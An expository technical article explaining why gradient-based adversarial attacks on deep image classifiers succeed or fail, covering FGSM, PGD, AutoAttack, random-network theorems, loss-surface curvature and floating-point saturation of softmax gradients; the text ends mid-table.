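# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks succeed or fail: the loss surface and saturated confidence in deep classifiers

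## How gradient-based attacks work and what counts as failure

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong even though its true class is the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a misclassified near-copy that a person could hardly tell from the original. Most attacks since then use the gradient to calculate which small change to the input raises the network's error fastest, and then make that change. This usually works against an ordinarily trained network, but sometimes the classifier stays correct and confident however far the attacker pushes the image. The classifier may be robust, or the attacker may just have searched in the wrong place, and telling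 these apart depends on the details of what the attack computes.

### The classifier and its loss surface

A classifier maps an input x (for an image, a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1) to one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Confidence means the probability p_y of the true class y, unless a sentence names another class. The logit margin is z_y minus the highest other logit, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction.

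Training changes the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y. This loss is near zero when confidence is near 1 and grows without limit as confidence falls towards 0. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x. The loss is then a surface over the d input dimensions, and its slope at x is the input gradient g = ∇ₓL, which has one component per pixel value. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes g in one forward and one backward pass.

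The attacker adds a perturbation δ whose size, measured by a norm, may not exceed a budget ε. The L∞ or max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common max-norm budget is 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values move by 8 of its 255 brightness steps. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, it is 0.3. None of these norms matches human perception well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole photograph by one pixel is hard to see yet produces a large L2 change. Even a perfect search within such a budget therefore leaves other invisible changes untested.

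### The fast gradient sign method

Close to x the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

Suppose the only limit is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The terms of the sum then do not interact, and the attacker can maximise each one separately, raising a pixel value by the full ε where g_i is positive and lowering it by ε where g_i is negative. This gives

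δ = ε · sign(g)

and raises the linearised loss by ε Σ|g_i|, which is ε‖g‖₁. No permitted perturbation does better, because g_i δ_i can never exceed ε|g_i|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published this step as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The argument extends to other norms. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) contains a short proof that, under an Lp limit, the largest possible gain is ε times the dual norm of g, meaning the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under an L2 limit the best perturbation points straight along g and gains ε‖g‖₂.

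All of this is exact for the linearised loss, and also for the real loss in logistic regression, because there the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to raise the error of a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They hypothesised that deep networks are also close to linear. If n inputs feed a linear unit whose weights have average magnitude m, the sign perturbation shifts its output by εmn, so with thousands of inputs many tiny changes add up to a large one. At the same ε, a maxout network, which is a deep network of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images of MNIST digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. This supports the hypothesis, although the attack failed on about one image in ten.

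The sign step does not follow the gradient's direction. If no component of g is zero, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

The cosine of the angle between a gradient g with d components and its sign vector is ‖g‖₁/(√d‖g‖₂). This equals 1 only if all components have the same magnitude, and it approaches 1/√d when one component is much larger than the rest. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-dimensional example in which the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and the angle is 33.7 degrees. If the components are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of |g_i| is σ√(2/π). In high dimensions, ‖g‖₁ is then close to dσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖₂ is close to σ√d, so the cosine is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The angle is wider for a real input gradient that is concentrated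 on fewer pixels.

Cheng and colleagues regard this angle as a bias that weakens attacks, and report that steps closer to the true gradient direction improved transfer attacks by up to 27.5%. However, their derivation compares steps of equal Euclidean length. Under a max-norm budget, a single step along the gradient must be scaled so that its largest component fits within ε, which makes its gain ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖_∞. With 3,072 Gaussian components, the largest is typically about 3.7σ, and the sign step gains roughly three times as much. The objection is stronger for the small steps of an iterated attack, where one pixel can move further than another without leaving the budget. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the sign map as the direction in which the loss increases most, which is correct under the max norm but not the Euclidean norm.

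### Projected gradient descent

FGSM spends the whole budget on a single reading of the slope. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent, PGD, as the standard attack. PGD reads the slope again after every small step. Under a max-norm budget it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image in every pixel value.
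2. Compute the input gradient there and move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: return any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original, or has left the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from new random points, and count the attack as successful if any run reaches a misclassified image.

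The update is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts at its original level and always moves in the same direction reaches its limit in four steps. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shortens δ if it is longer than ε. The number of steps is a poor measure of the attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations.

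A made-up one-pixel example shows why random starts matter. Let δ range from −1 to 1 and let the logit margin be 0.5 − 0.2δ + δ³. At δ = 0 the margin falls as δ increases, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the margin is 1.3 and the classifier is more confident. PGD from δ = 0 with small steps stalls near δ = 0.26, where the margin is 0.47. The adversarial example at δ = −1 has a margin of −0.3, and PGD reaches it from any start below −0.26. A little over a third of uniformly random starts are in that range, so five restarts succeed about nine times in ten. With thousands of pixels, the share of good starts may be far smaller, and the attacker does not know it in advance.

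### Goals and losses

The attacks so far are untargeted, meaning that they aim for any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t and lowers L(x, t) instead of raising L(x, y). The original attack by Szegedy and colleagues was targeted, and it searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces the chosen label rather than limiting its size in advance. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a fast untargeted attack that also seeks a minimal perturbation. It linearises the classifier at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of the linear version and repeats until the label changes.

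The attacker also chooses the loss. After a small rearrangement of the formula that Croce and Hein give, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇ₓ(z_i − z_y)

Each term raises the score of one incorrect class relative to the true class, weighted by the incorrect class's probability. These weights sum to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as confidence in the true class approaches 1, and floating-point arithmetic can round it to exactly zero.

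Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner avoided the softmax by working on the logits. The manual of an attack library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), gives the untargeted form of their loss, which the attacker minimises:

ℓ(x′) = max( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i + κ, 0 )

Carlini and Wagner's loss term reaches zero exactly when some other class's logit leads the true class's by at least κ. With κ = 0, any change of label is enough, and a larger κ requires a larger lead. In the targeted form, the chosen class t must lead all others by κ. Their attack combines this term with a penalty on the L2 size of the perturbation. PGD can instead maximise the simpler loss that Croce and Hein write down, max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. Its gradient is the gradient of the runner-up's logit minus that of the true class's logit, with no probability factor. This loss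 is also zero at the decision boundary, whereas no single cross-entropy value identifies the boundary when there are more than two classes. For example, an input with p_y = 0.4 may be classified correctly or incorrectly, depending on how the other classes share the remaining 0.6.

### Access to the model, and AutoAttack

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute g directly. A transfer attack needs neither, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues gave an early demonstration that this can work. Perturbed digits made for one small MNIST network caused 20.3% errors on another with narrower layers, while random noise of greater average size caused none. In the opposite direction, the rate was only 6.6%. In a query-based attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs.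 One method estimates the gradient by slightly changing each pixel value in turn. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that this takes 120,001 queries per gradient for a 200 × 200 colour image. Random search, which proposes a change and keeps it if the true class's score drops, needs fewer queries.

Since these methods fail on different inputs, Croce and Hein bundled four of them into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, for 100 iterations. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls.
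- Auto-PGD on a targeted "difference of logits ratio" loss, against nine target classes. This loss divides a difference of logits by another difference of logits, so multiplying all logits by a constant does not affect it.
- FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack, also against nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks in the bundle. Croce and Hein proposed the bundle in 2020 as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

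### Three reasons why an attack fails

An attack can fail to find a misclassified image for three reasons. First, there may be no adversarial example within the budget. This is easy to check for a linear two-class model, because a max-norm attacker can shift the score w·x + b by at most ε‖w‖₁, so an input whose score is further than that from zero is safe. For a deep network, checking it requires a proof about every point in the allowed region. Second, an adversarial example may exist where the gradient does not lead. This happened with the single pixel above, where the attacker computed the slope correctly but it pointed the wrong way. Third, an adversarial example may exist but the attacker computed the gradient wrongly, for instance because a saturated softmax rounded it to zero or because the model contains a step with no usable derivative. In this case, the correct gradient might have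 led to a misclassified image.

Gradient masking is the common name for both cases in which an adversarial example exists but the gradient does not help to find it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term for models without useful gradients, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains that gradients can be useless because they are too small, too noisy, or point in the wrong direction. Masking can be deliberate or accidental. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it more geometrically, as the local gradient not usefully aligning with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. However, Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, in experiments where PGD worked well.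 Some misalignment is therefore normal, and the term is better reserved for models on which following the gradient reaches no adversarial example at all.

A very large budget can rule out true robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that on some datasets FGSM left part of the images correctly classified even when they made ε very large. But a max-norm budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image a single label, which is wrong for all the other classes, so an attack that still fails on most images at this budget has failed as a search. (The grey image is no adversarial example in the strict sense, because its true class has gone, but it serves to test the attack.)

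At ordinary budgets, an attack generally cannot establish the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right at every point within the budget, because it visits only a finite number of points. One forward pass confirms any error it finds, but if it finds none, there may still be errors at points it didn't visit. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for the same test inputs, and adding attacks cannot raise it. In Croce and Hein's tests, for example, a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues classified 79.28% of clean images correctly. FAB left that figure unchanged, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered it to 39.99%, targeted Auto-PGD to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%. The model withstood all four attacks on 18.50% of images, whereas Xiao and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

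A lower bound on robust accuracy has to come from a proof. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST model with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so a stronger attack could lower that figure by at most 0.64 percentage points.

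## Mathematical results on when a gradient step succeeds

A step along the gradient flips a classifier's decision if the slope is steep enough relative to the logit margin and stays roughly constant over the step. Mathematicians have proved that both conditions hold for several kinds of network with random weights, but they have proved far less about trained networks. A short calculation shows how an attack can fail even with an exact gradient.

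### Many small changes in high dimension

A linear two-class classifier can predict the sign of the score w·x, where each of the d inputs is +1 or −1 and each weight is +1/√d or −1/√d. If the signs of the inputs are unrelated to the signs of the weights, most of the d products cancel and the score is typically about 1 in size. If the score is exactly 1 and an attacker moves each input by ε against the sign of its weight, every change lowers the score by ε/√d. The score therefore falls by d · ε/√d = ε√d in total and changes sign once ε exceeds 1/√d. This threshold is 0.1 for 100 inputs, 0.018 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.0026 for the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

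This applies the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to specific numbers. If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, the score typically moves by only ε, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 55 times less than with the aligned change. Training on random noise therefore gave little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues added ε or −ε at random to every pixel during training, their maxout network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM digits, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise.

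However, high dimension alone does not guarantee that a gradient step succeeds. The example assumed that the inputs are unrelated to the weights, but training aligns the two. If each input has a small component s that agrees in sign with its weight, these components add up to a score of s√d, which grows with dimension as fast as the attacker's shift. The attacker then needs an ε of about s in any dimension. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit perturbation that turns a score of w·x into −w·x by changing every input by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁. Success therefore depends on the size of the score relative to ‖w‖₁. In the logistic regression model that misclassified nearly every digit under FGSM with ε = 0.25, almost all scores must have been smaller than a quarter of ‖w‖₁.

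### From a linear function to a network

Let f now be a network with a single output whose sign is the predicted class. If f were linear, the boundary would lie at a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove a simple bound on the error of this estimate. Take the step along the gradient that would change a linear function by η. Let r be the largest change in the gradient anywhere within that distance, as a fraction of the gradient's length at x. The output then changes by η, give or take r|η|. The step therefore flips the decision if

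(1 − r) |η| > |f(x)|

With r = 0.1, for example, it is enough to go 12% further than the linear estimate.

A proof that one step works has to show that the output is not too large, that the gradient is not too small, and that r is well below 1. The random-network theorems assume that the weights are drawn at random, mostly from Gaussian distributions, as they are before training, and scaled so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. For an input of Euclidean length √d, whose entries are about 1 in size, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size, so a step of length 1 should be about right. This is 1/√d of the input's length, the same distance as changing a single pixel by its typical value. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows steps about 3.5 times as long.

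### Theorems for random networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The networks have random weights and a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any fixed non-zero input x of dimension d, and for nearly every draw of the weights, gradient flow flips the sign of the output within a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient flow is the limit of an attack that recomputes the gradient after each step, as the step size shrinks to zero.

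The proof depends on a property of random matrices with many more columns than rows. Even without a large fraction of its columns, such a matrix still maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of fixed radius. A ReLU unit that outputs zero effectively deletes a column from the next weight matrix. Whichever units switch on or off near x, enough stay active to keep the norm of the gradient, which is a product of these reduced matrices, above some constant. Gradient flow therefore moves the output toward zero by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance, and soon reaches zero. This holds even if the gradient changes direction along the way, because the flow follows it.

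A single step cannot follow a turning gradient, so the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues relies on a stronger property, that the gradient barely changes along the step. For networks with one hidden layer of k units and smooth activation functions, they showed that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of f (its matrix of second derivatives) is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Over a step of length 1, a gradient of length 1 therefore changes by only about 1/√d. The surface may be complicated at distances of order √d, comparable to the length of the input, but the attacker never has to go that far.

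ReLU networks have no useful Hessian, because their gradient is constant until a unit switches on or off and then jumps. Bubeck and colleagues instead bounded the number of units that switch. For a move of length R in d dimensions, the probability that a given unit switches is at most R√(2 ln d / d) + 1/d. With R = 1 and d = 3,072, this bound is about 7%, and the random contributions of the switching units largely cancel. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs, though not exponentially many. They add that moving along the sum of the hidden weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight, would also work for these networks. This direction does not depend on the input, so it would be a universal perturbation.

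A proof for deeper networks must control how changes in one layer spread to the next. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allowed any constant number of layers and a wide range of widths, including all cases where each width is at most a polynomial in any other. They wrote the change in the gradient between two nearby points as a sum with one term per layer, where each term counts only the units that switch in that layer. They then bounded each term using the narrowest earlier layer, because the image of a small ball around x has at most as many dimensions as that layer has units. The perturbation is again of order ‖x‖/√d, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth.

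These constants make the theorem hard to apply to any real network. The proof assumes that the smallest width is at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), multiplied by a factor for the desired probability, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max is the largest width. With C = 1, one hidden layer and a largest width of 1,000, this expression exceeds 10²⁰⁰. The phenomenon appears at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues drew random networks with one to six hidden layers and looked for a gradient step that changed the sign. With one hidden layer, they found such a step for every sample once d and k were above 50. With more layers, they also found one for every sample, but at larger values of d and k.

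Depth can also remove adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers is at least d³ and the layers are suitably wide, then with probability at least 0.9 the output has the same sign for all inputs. This happens because each random ReLU layer shrinks the angle between different inputs. By the formula they use, two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one very wide layer and 60 degrees apart after two. After enough layers, the vectors reaching the output unit point in nearly the same direction for all inputs. Every attack on such a network fails because there are no adversarial examples to find, but the network is also useless as a classifier.

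Earlier results limited the network's width, which left open the possibility that extremely wide networks are more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they are not, and allowed much less regular activation functions. They showed that f is nearly linear only along the line that the attacker follows, not in a whole ball around x. The proof is delicate because the line's direction depends on the same random weights as f. To handle this, they separated the part of the weights that determines the gradient from the rest, and treated the rest as a fresh random draw.

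These theorems all concern fully connected networks, but image classifiers traditionally use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the result to random convolutional networks of constant depth whose width does not increase too much between layers. For a fixed input with entries no larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. The shared filters make a convolutional layer much less random than a full matrix of the same size, so Daniely and Mehalel used a Fourier decomposition to split the layer into small blocks that they could analyse separately.

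Given these estimates, their proof sketch is short. Suppose that the output has absolute value at most a, that the gradient at x has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following gradient flow for a length of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Their full proof also covers a single gradient step. It assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. The distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d.

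Some other theorems explain why adversarial examples exist without explaining why gradients find them. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple synthetic dataset on which any classifier's error rate limits the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point. Montanari and Wu observe that such geometric arguments show that errors are close to most inputs, but not that a computationally efficient attack can find them. The arguments also apply to every possible classifier, which Daniely and Schacham consider a weakness in explaining adversarial examples, because people classify the same images without being fooled. Their own theorem allows a robust classifier to exist and implies only that a random network is unlikely to be one.

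### How curvature can stop a step

The size of the curvature determines whether a gradient step is certain to succeed. Let the attacker move in a fixed direction and let M(ε) be the logit margin after a step of size ε. Write m for the margin at the start and g for the rate at which it initially falls. If the second derivative of M never exceeds κ along the way, Taylor's theorem gives

M(ε) ≤ m − gε + κε²/2

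The right-hand side is lowest at ε = g/κ, where it equals m − g²/(2κ). This is negative exactly when

g² > 2κm

In that case the bound first reaches zero at ε = (g − √(g² − 2κm))/κ, and a slightly longer step is certain to cause a misclassification if the budget allows it. Doubling the margin doubles the curvature-free distance m/g and halves the curvature the attack can tolerate. The following values are for m = 2 and g = 4.

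| Curvature κ | Lowest value of the bound | Step at the lowest value | Steps certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no minimum | none | above 0.50 |
| 1 | −6.00 | 4.00 | 0.54 to 7.46 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 to 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | none |

With κ = 1, the curvature moves the crossing only from 0.50 to about 0.54. If the margin follows the quadratic with κ = 5, it falls from 2 to 0.4 at ε = 0.8, then rises back to 2 at ε = 1.6 and to 4 at ε = 2. In a two-class model, the confidence in the true class would go from 88% down to 60%, back to 88% and then up to 98%, so a step of ε = 2 would make the classifier more certain of the right answer even though the attacker followed the correct gradient.

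The row for κ = 3 shows how an attack can fail because it always uses its full budget. If the margin follows that quadratic, every step size between 0.67 and 2 produces a misclassification. FGSM with a budget of 3 steps past this range, to a margin of 3.5, where a two-class model is 97% confident in the true class. Trying shorter steps along the same line would find a misclassification with a few more forward passes.

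An attack can still succeed when the condition fails. κ is only an upper limit, so the real margin may fall faster than the bound, and an iterated attack can change direction as the gradient does. With more than two classes, g and κ should refer to the true class's logit minus the initial runner-up's. If a third class overtakes the runner-up along the way, the true margin is even lower than the bound.

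Multiplying all logits by a positive constant multiplies m, g and κ by the same constant, so the condition and the crossing point do not change. A network can therefore become far more confident without becoming harder to fool with this kind of step, as long as the attacker still obtains an accurate direction.

The condition also applies to sign steps if one measures slope and curvature along the sign vector. The slope is then the L1 norm of the margin's gradient, and the curvature can reach d times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue λ, because the sign vector has squared length d. For a gradient with independent Gaussian components and Euclidean length G, the sign step is guaranteed to succeed when roughly G² > πλm, while a step along the gradient requires G² > 2λm. The guarantee for the sign step therefore allows somewhat less curvature in the worst case.

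In the smooth random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, m and g are both about 1 and κ is about 1/√d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, g² then exceeds 2κm by a factor of √d/2, or about 28 for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. Whether the factor is similarly large in trained networks has to be measured.

### High confidence far from the data

The quadratic cannot describe a ReLU network at large distances, because the network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and its logits are exactly linear within each one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to determine what happens when an input x is multiplied by an ever larger factor α.

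Because the regions are convex, the ray αx cannot leave one and return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, every logit is a linear function of α. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, one class's logit eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions. For example, if there are two classes and their logits differ in slope by 0.5, increasing α by 20 adds 10 to the margin, and a margin of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%.

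The same reasoning applies to a ray that starts at an image and continues in an attack direction. Far enough along the ray, the network predicts the class whose logit rises fastest in the outermost region. This may be the true class, and the gradient at the starting image contains no information about that region. Suppose the margin of a two-class network falls from 2 to 0.4 with slope −4, and the ray then enters a region where the margin rises indefinitely with slope 1. At a distance of 10 from the start, the margin is 10 and the network is 99.995% confident in the correct answer. A plot of confidence against distance would show a small dip followed by near-certainty, even without numerical error or a special defence.

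Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Moving in a fixed sign direction stops changing the image after a distance of at most 1, because by then every pixel has reached 0 or 1 and clipping cancels any further movement. The theorem also gives no general bound on how large α has to be. It therefore explains what happens when an attack ignores the valid range and increases α indefinitely, but an attack with a budget of 8/255 may never come near the outermost region.

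Their experiments give some idea of the distances. They scaled up images of uniform random noise until a normally trained network reached 99.9% confidence in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house-number photographs of SVHN. Most of these inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers clipped them back to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% still received a confidence above 95%. But at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of uniformly random pixel values to exactly 1, so the CIFAR-10 network was mostly responding to nearly white images.

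Networks can also be highly confident on noise images within the valid pixel range. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average top-class confidence on smoothed noise images was 82.5%, and PGD raised it to 100.0% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.3. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure about noise and the nearby variants that produced the highest confidence. For CIFAR-10, this raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3 and cut the share of overconfident clipped images from 99.9% to 3.4%. Training can thus reduce overconfidence within the valid range and move its onset farther out beyond that range, but it cannot prevent a ReLU network from becoming overconfident at unlimited distance. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular points, instead assign almost equal probability to every class far from the data.

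### From random to trained weights

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Some evidence counts against a strict version of the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a line through the input space crosses from one linear region of a trained ReLU network to another. FGSM images lay in different regions from their originals, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than random directions did. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

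That conclusion is too strong if we assume only that the gradient changes little. In a random network with 10,000 hidden units, a successful step may switch several hundred units, crossing a boundary each time, yet leave the gradient nearly unchanged. How much the gradient changes depends on both the number of crossings and the size of the change at each one. The comparison is still a useful warning that random directions understate the nonlinearity an attacker encounters.

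Proofs for trained networks exist only under narrow conditions. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 result for two-layer ReLU networks, which assumes that training converges to a network that classifies all its training examples correctly. Such networks are not robust if the number of training examples is at most √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, this limit is 28 images, but the full training set has 60,000. Experiments have covered deeper networks and larger training sets. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to distinguish odd from even digits, after scaling each image to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This distance agrees with the order of magnitude in their theorem, ‖x‖/√d, which is 1 for these images. However, the theorem requires hidden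 layers of decreasing width, and the hidden layers in their experiments all had the same width.

Theorems about random weights show that a network can be vulnerable to a gradient step without any flaw in its data or training, since most networks of these kinds are vulnerable before training begins. They cannot show that a particular trained network is vulnerable, because their probabilities refer to random draws of the weights, and training selects weights that such a draw would almost never produce. An attack that fails on a trained network therefore doesn't contradict them. Training also raises the margins on the training examples and may change the gradients and the curvature in either direction. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that is constant around each training point, although nothing guarantees that ordinary training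 will find it.

The inequality (1 − r)|η| > |f(x)| does not depend on random weights, however, and an attacker can use it to learn from some failed steps. Let f be the true class's logit minus the runner-up's, and suppose the attacker takes a gradient step that would lower a linear f by twice its current value. If the class does not change and the gradient was correct, then r must be at least 1/2. This means that somewhere within that step's length of x, the gradient differs from the gradient at x by at least half the latter's length. The attacker then knows that the surface bends sharply near x, but not whether an adversarial example lies in another direction.

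## Numerical analysis of saturated confidence and vanishing gradients

An attacker can learn about the loss surface from a failed gradient step only if the computer calculated the gradient correctly, which it may not do when the network is very confident. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no predictions and removes no adversarial examples, but it can make the attack fail for a purely numerical reason, because the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

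### How the gradient shrinks as the margin grows

Differentiating L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j) and using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the probability-weighted sum from the first section:

∇L = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

Let m be the logit margin. The runner-up has probability p_y e^(−m), the highest of any incorrect class. With K classes, the length of the loss gradient is therefore at most (K − 1)e^(−m) times the length of the longest logit-difference gradient. The factor e^(−m) is 0.000045 at a margin of 10, 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 20 and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at 100. Even when the loss gradient is this small, the logit differences may be steep, so a short step may change the prediction.

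For example, a two-class model with a logit margin of 2 gives the wrong class a probability of 12%. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the margin to 20 and cuts that probability to 2 × 10⁻⁹. Although the margin then changes ten times faster with the input, the gradient of the loss is almost six million times smaller.

### Two thresholds in 32-bit arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and a separate exponent. It can store 10⁻³⁰ to about seven decimal digits, but it cannot store 1 + 10⁻³⁰, because the next representable number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³.

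In a two-class model, p_y = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Once e^(−m) falls below 2⁻²⁴, which is half the gap above 1, the computer rounds the sum to 1 and calculates p_y as exactly 1. This happens at a margin of 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. (If the computer rounded only the final probability, the threshold would be 17.3.)

The effect on the gradient depends on how the software arranges the calculation. Croce and Hein write the gradient as

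∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

and standard backpropagation through the softmax uses the same coefficients. Above a margin of about 17, the true class's coefficient p_y − 1 is exactly zero, but the other coefficients survive. At a margin of 20, the runner-up's coefficient is still accurate to about seven digits. The attack therefore tries to raise the runner-up's logit without trying to lower the true class's.

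Without the true class's term, the attack can move in the wrong direction. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient is (5, 1) for the true class's logit and (3, 2) for the runner-up's. The runner-up's gradient minus the true class's is (−2, 1), so a sign step of size ε lowers the true class's margin by 3ε. If the true class's term is missing, the attacker takes the sign of (3, 2) and increases both pixels. This raises the runner-up's logit by 5ε and the true class's by 6ε, so the margin grows by ε.

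The coefficient becomes inaccurate before it rounds to zero. Rounding the sum 1 + e^(−m) can introduce an error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. This maximum error is about 0.1% of the true coefficient at a margin of 10, 7% at 14 and 53% at 16.

At much larger margins, the other coefficients vanish too. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, and e^(−m) reaches it at a margin of 103.28, the threshold given in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023). Beyond this point the whole gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Averaging the loss over a batch of 128 images divides each gradient by 128, which lowers the threshold by 4.9. Hardware that replaces numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero lowers it to about 87.

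Yu and Xu measure every logit relative to the largest one, so the true class's term drops out of their formula whenever the prediction is correct. Their threshold therefore describes when the gradient vanishes completely, but not the partial loss that starts near a logit gap of 17 in standard software.

The same arithmetic gives both thresholds for other number formats. The following values are for two classes. Rounding of the sum 1 + e^(−m) determines the first column of margins, and the smallest positive number in each format determines the second.

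| Format | True class's coefficient becomes zero | All coefficients become zero |
|---|---|---|
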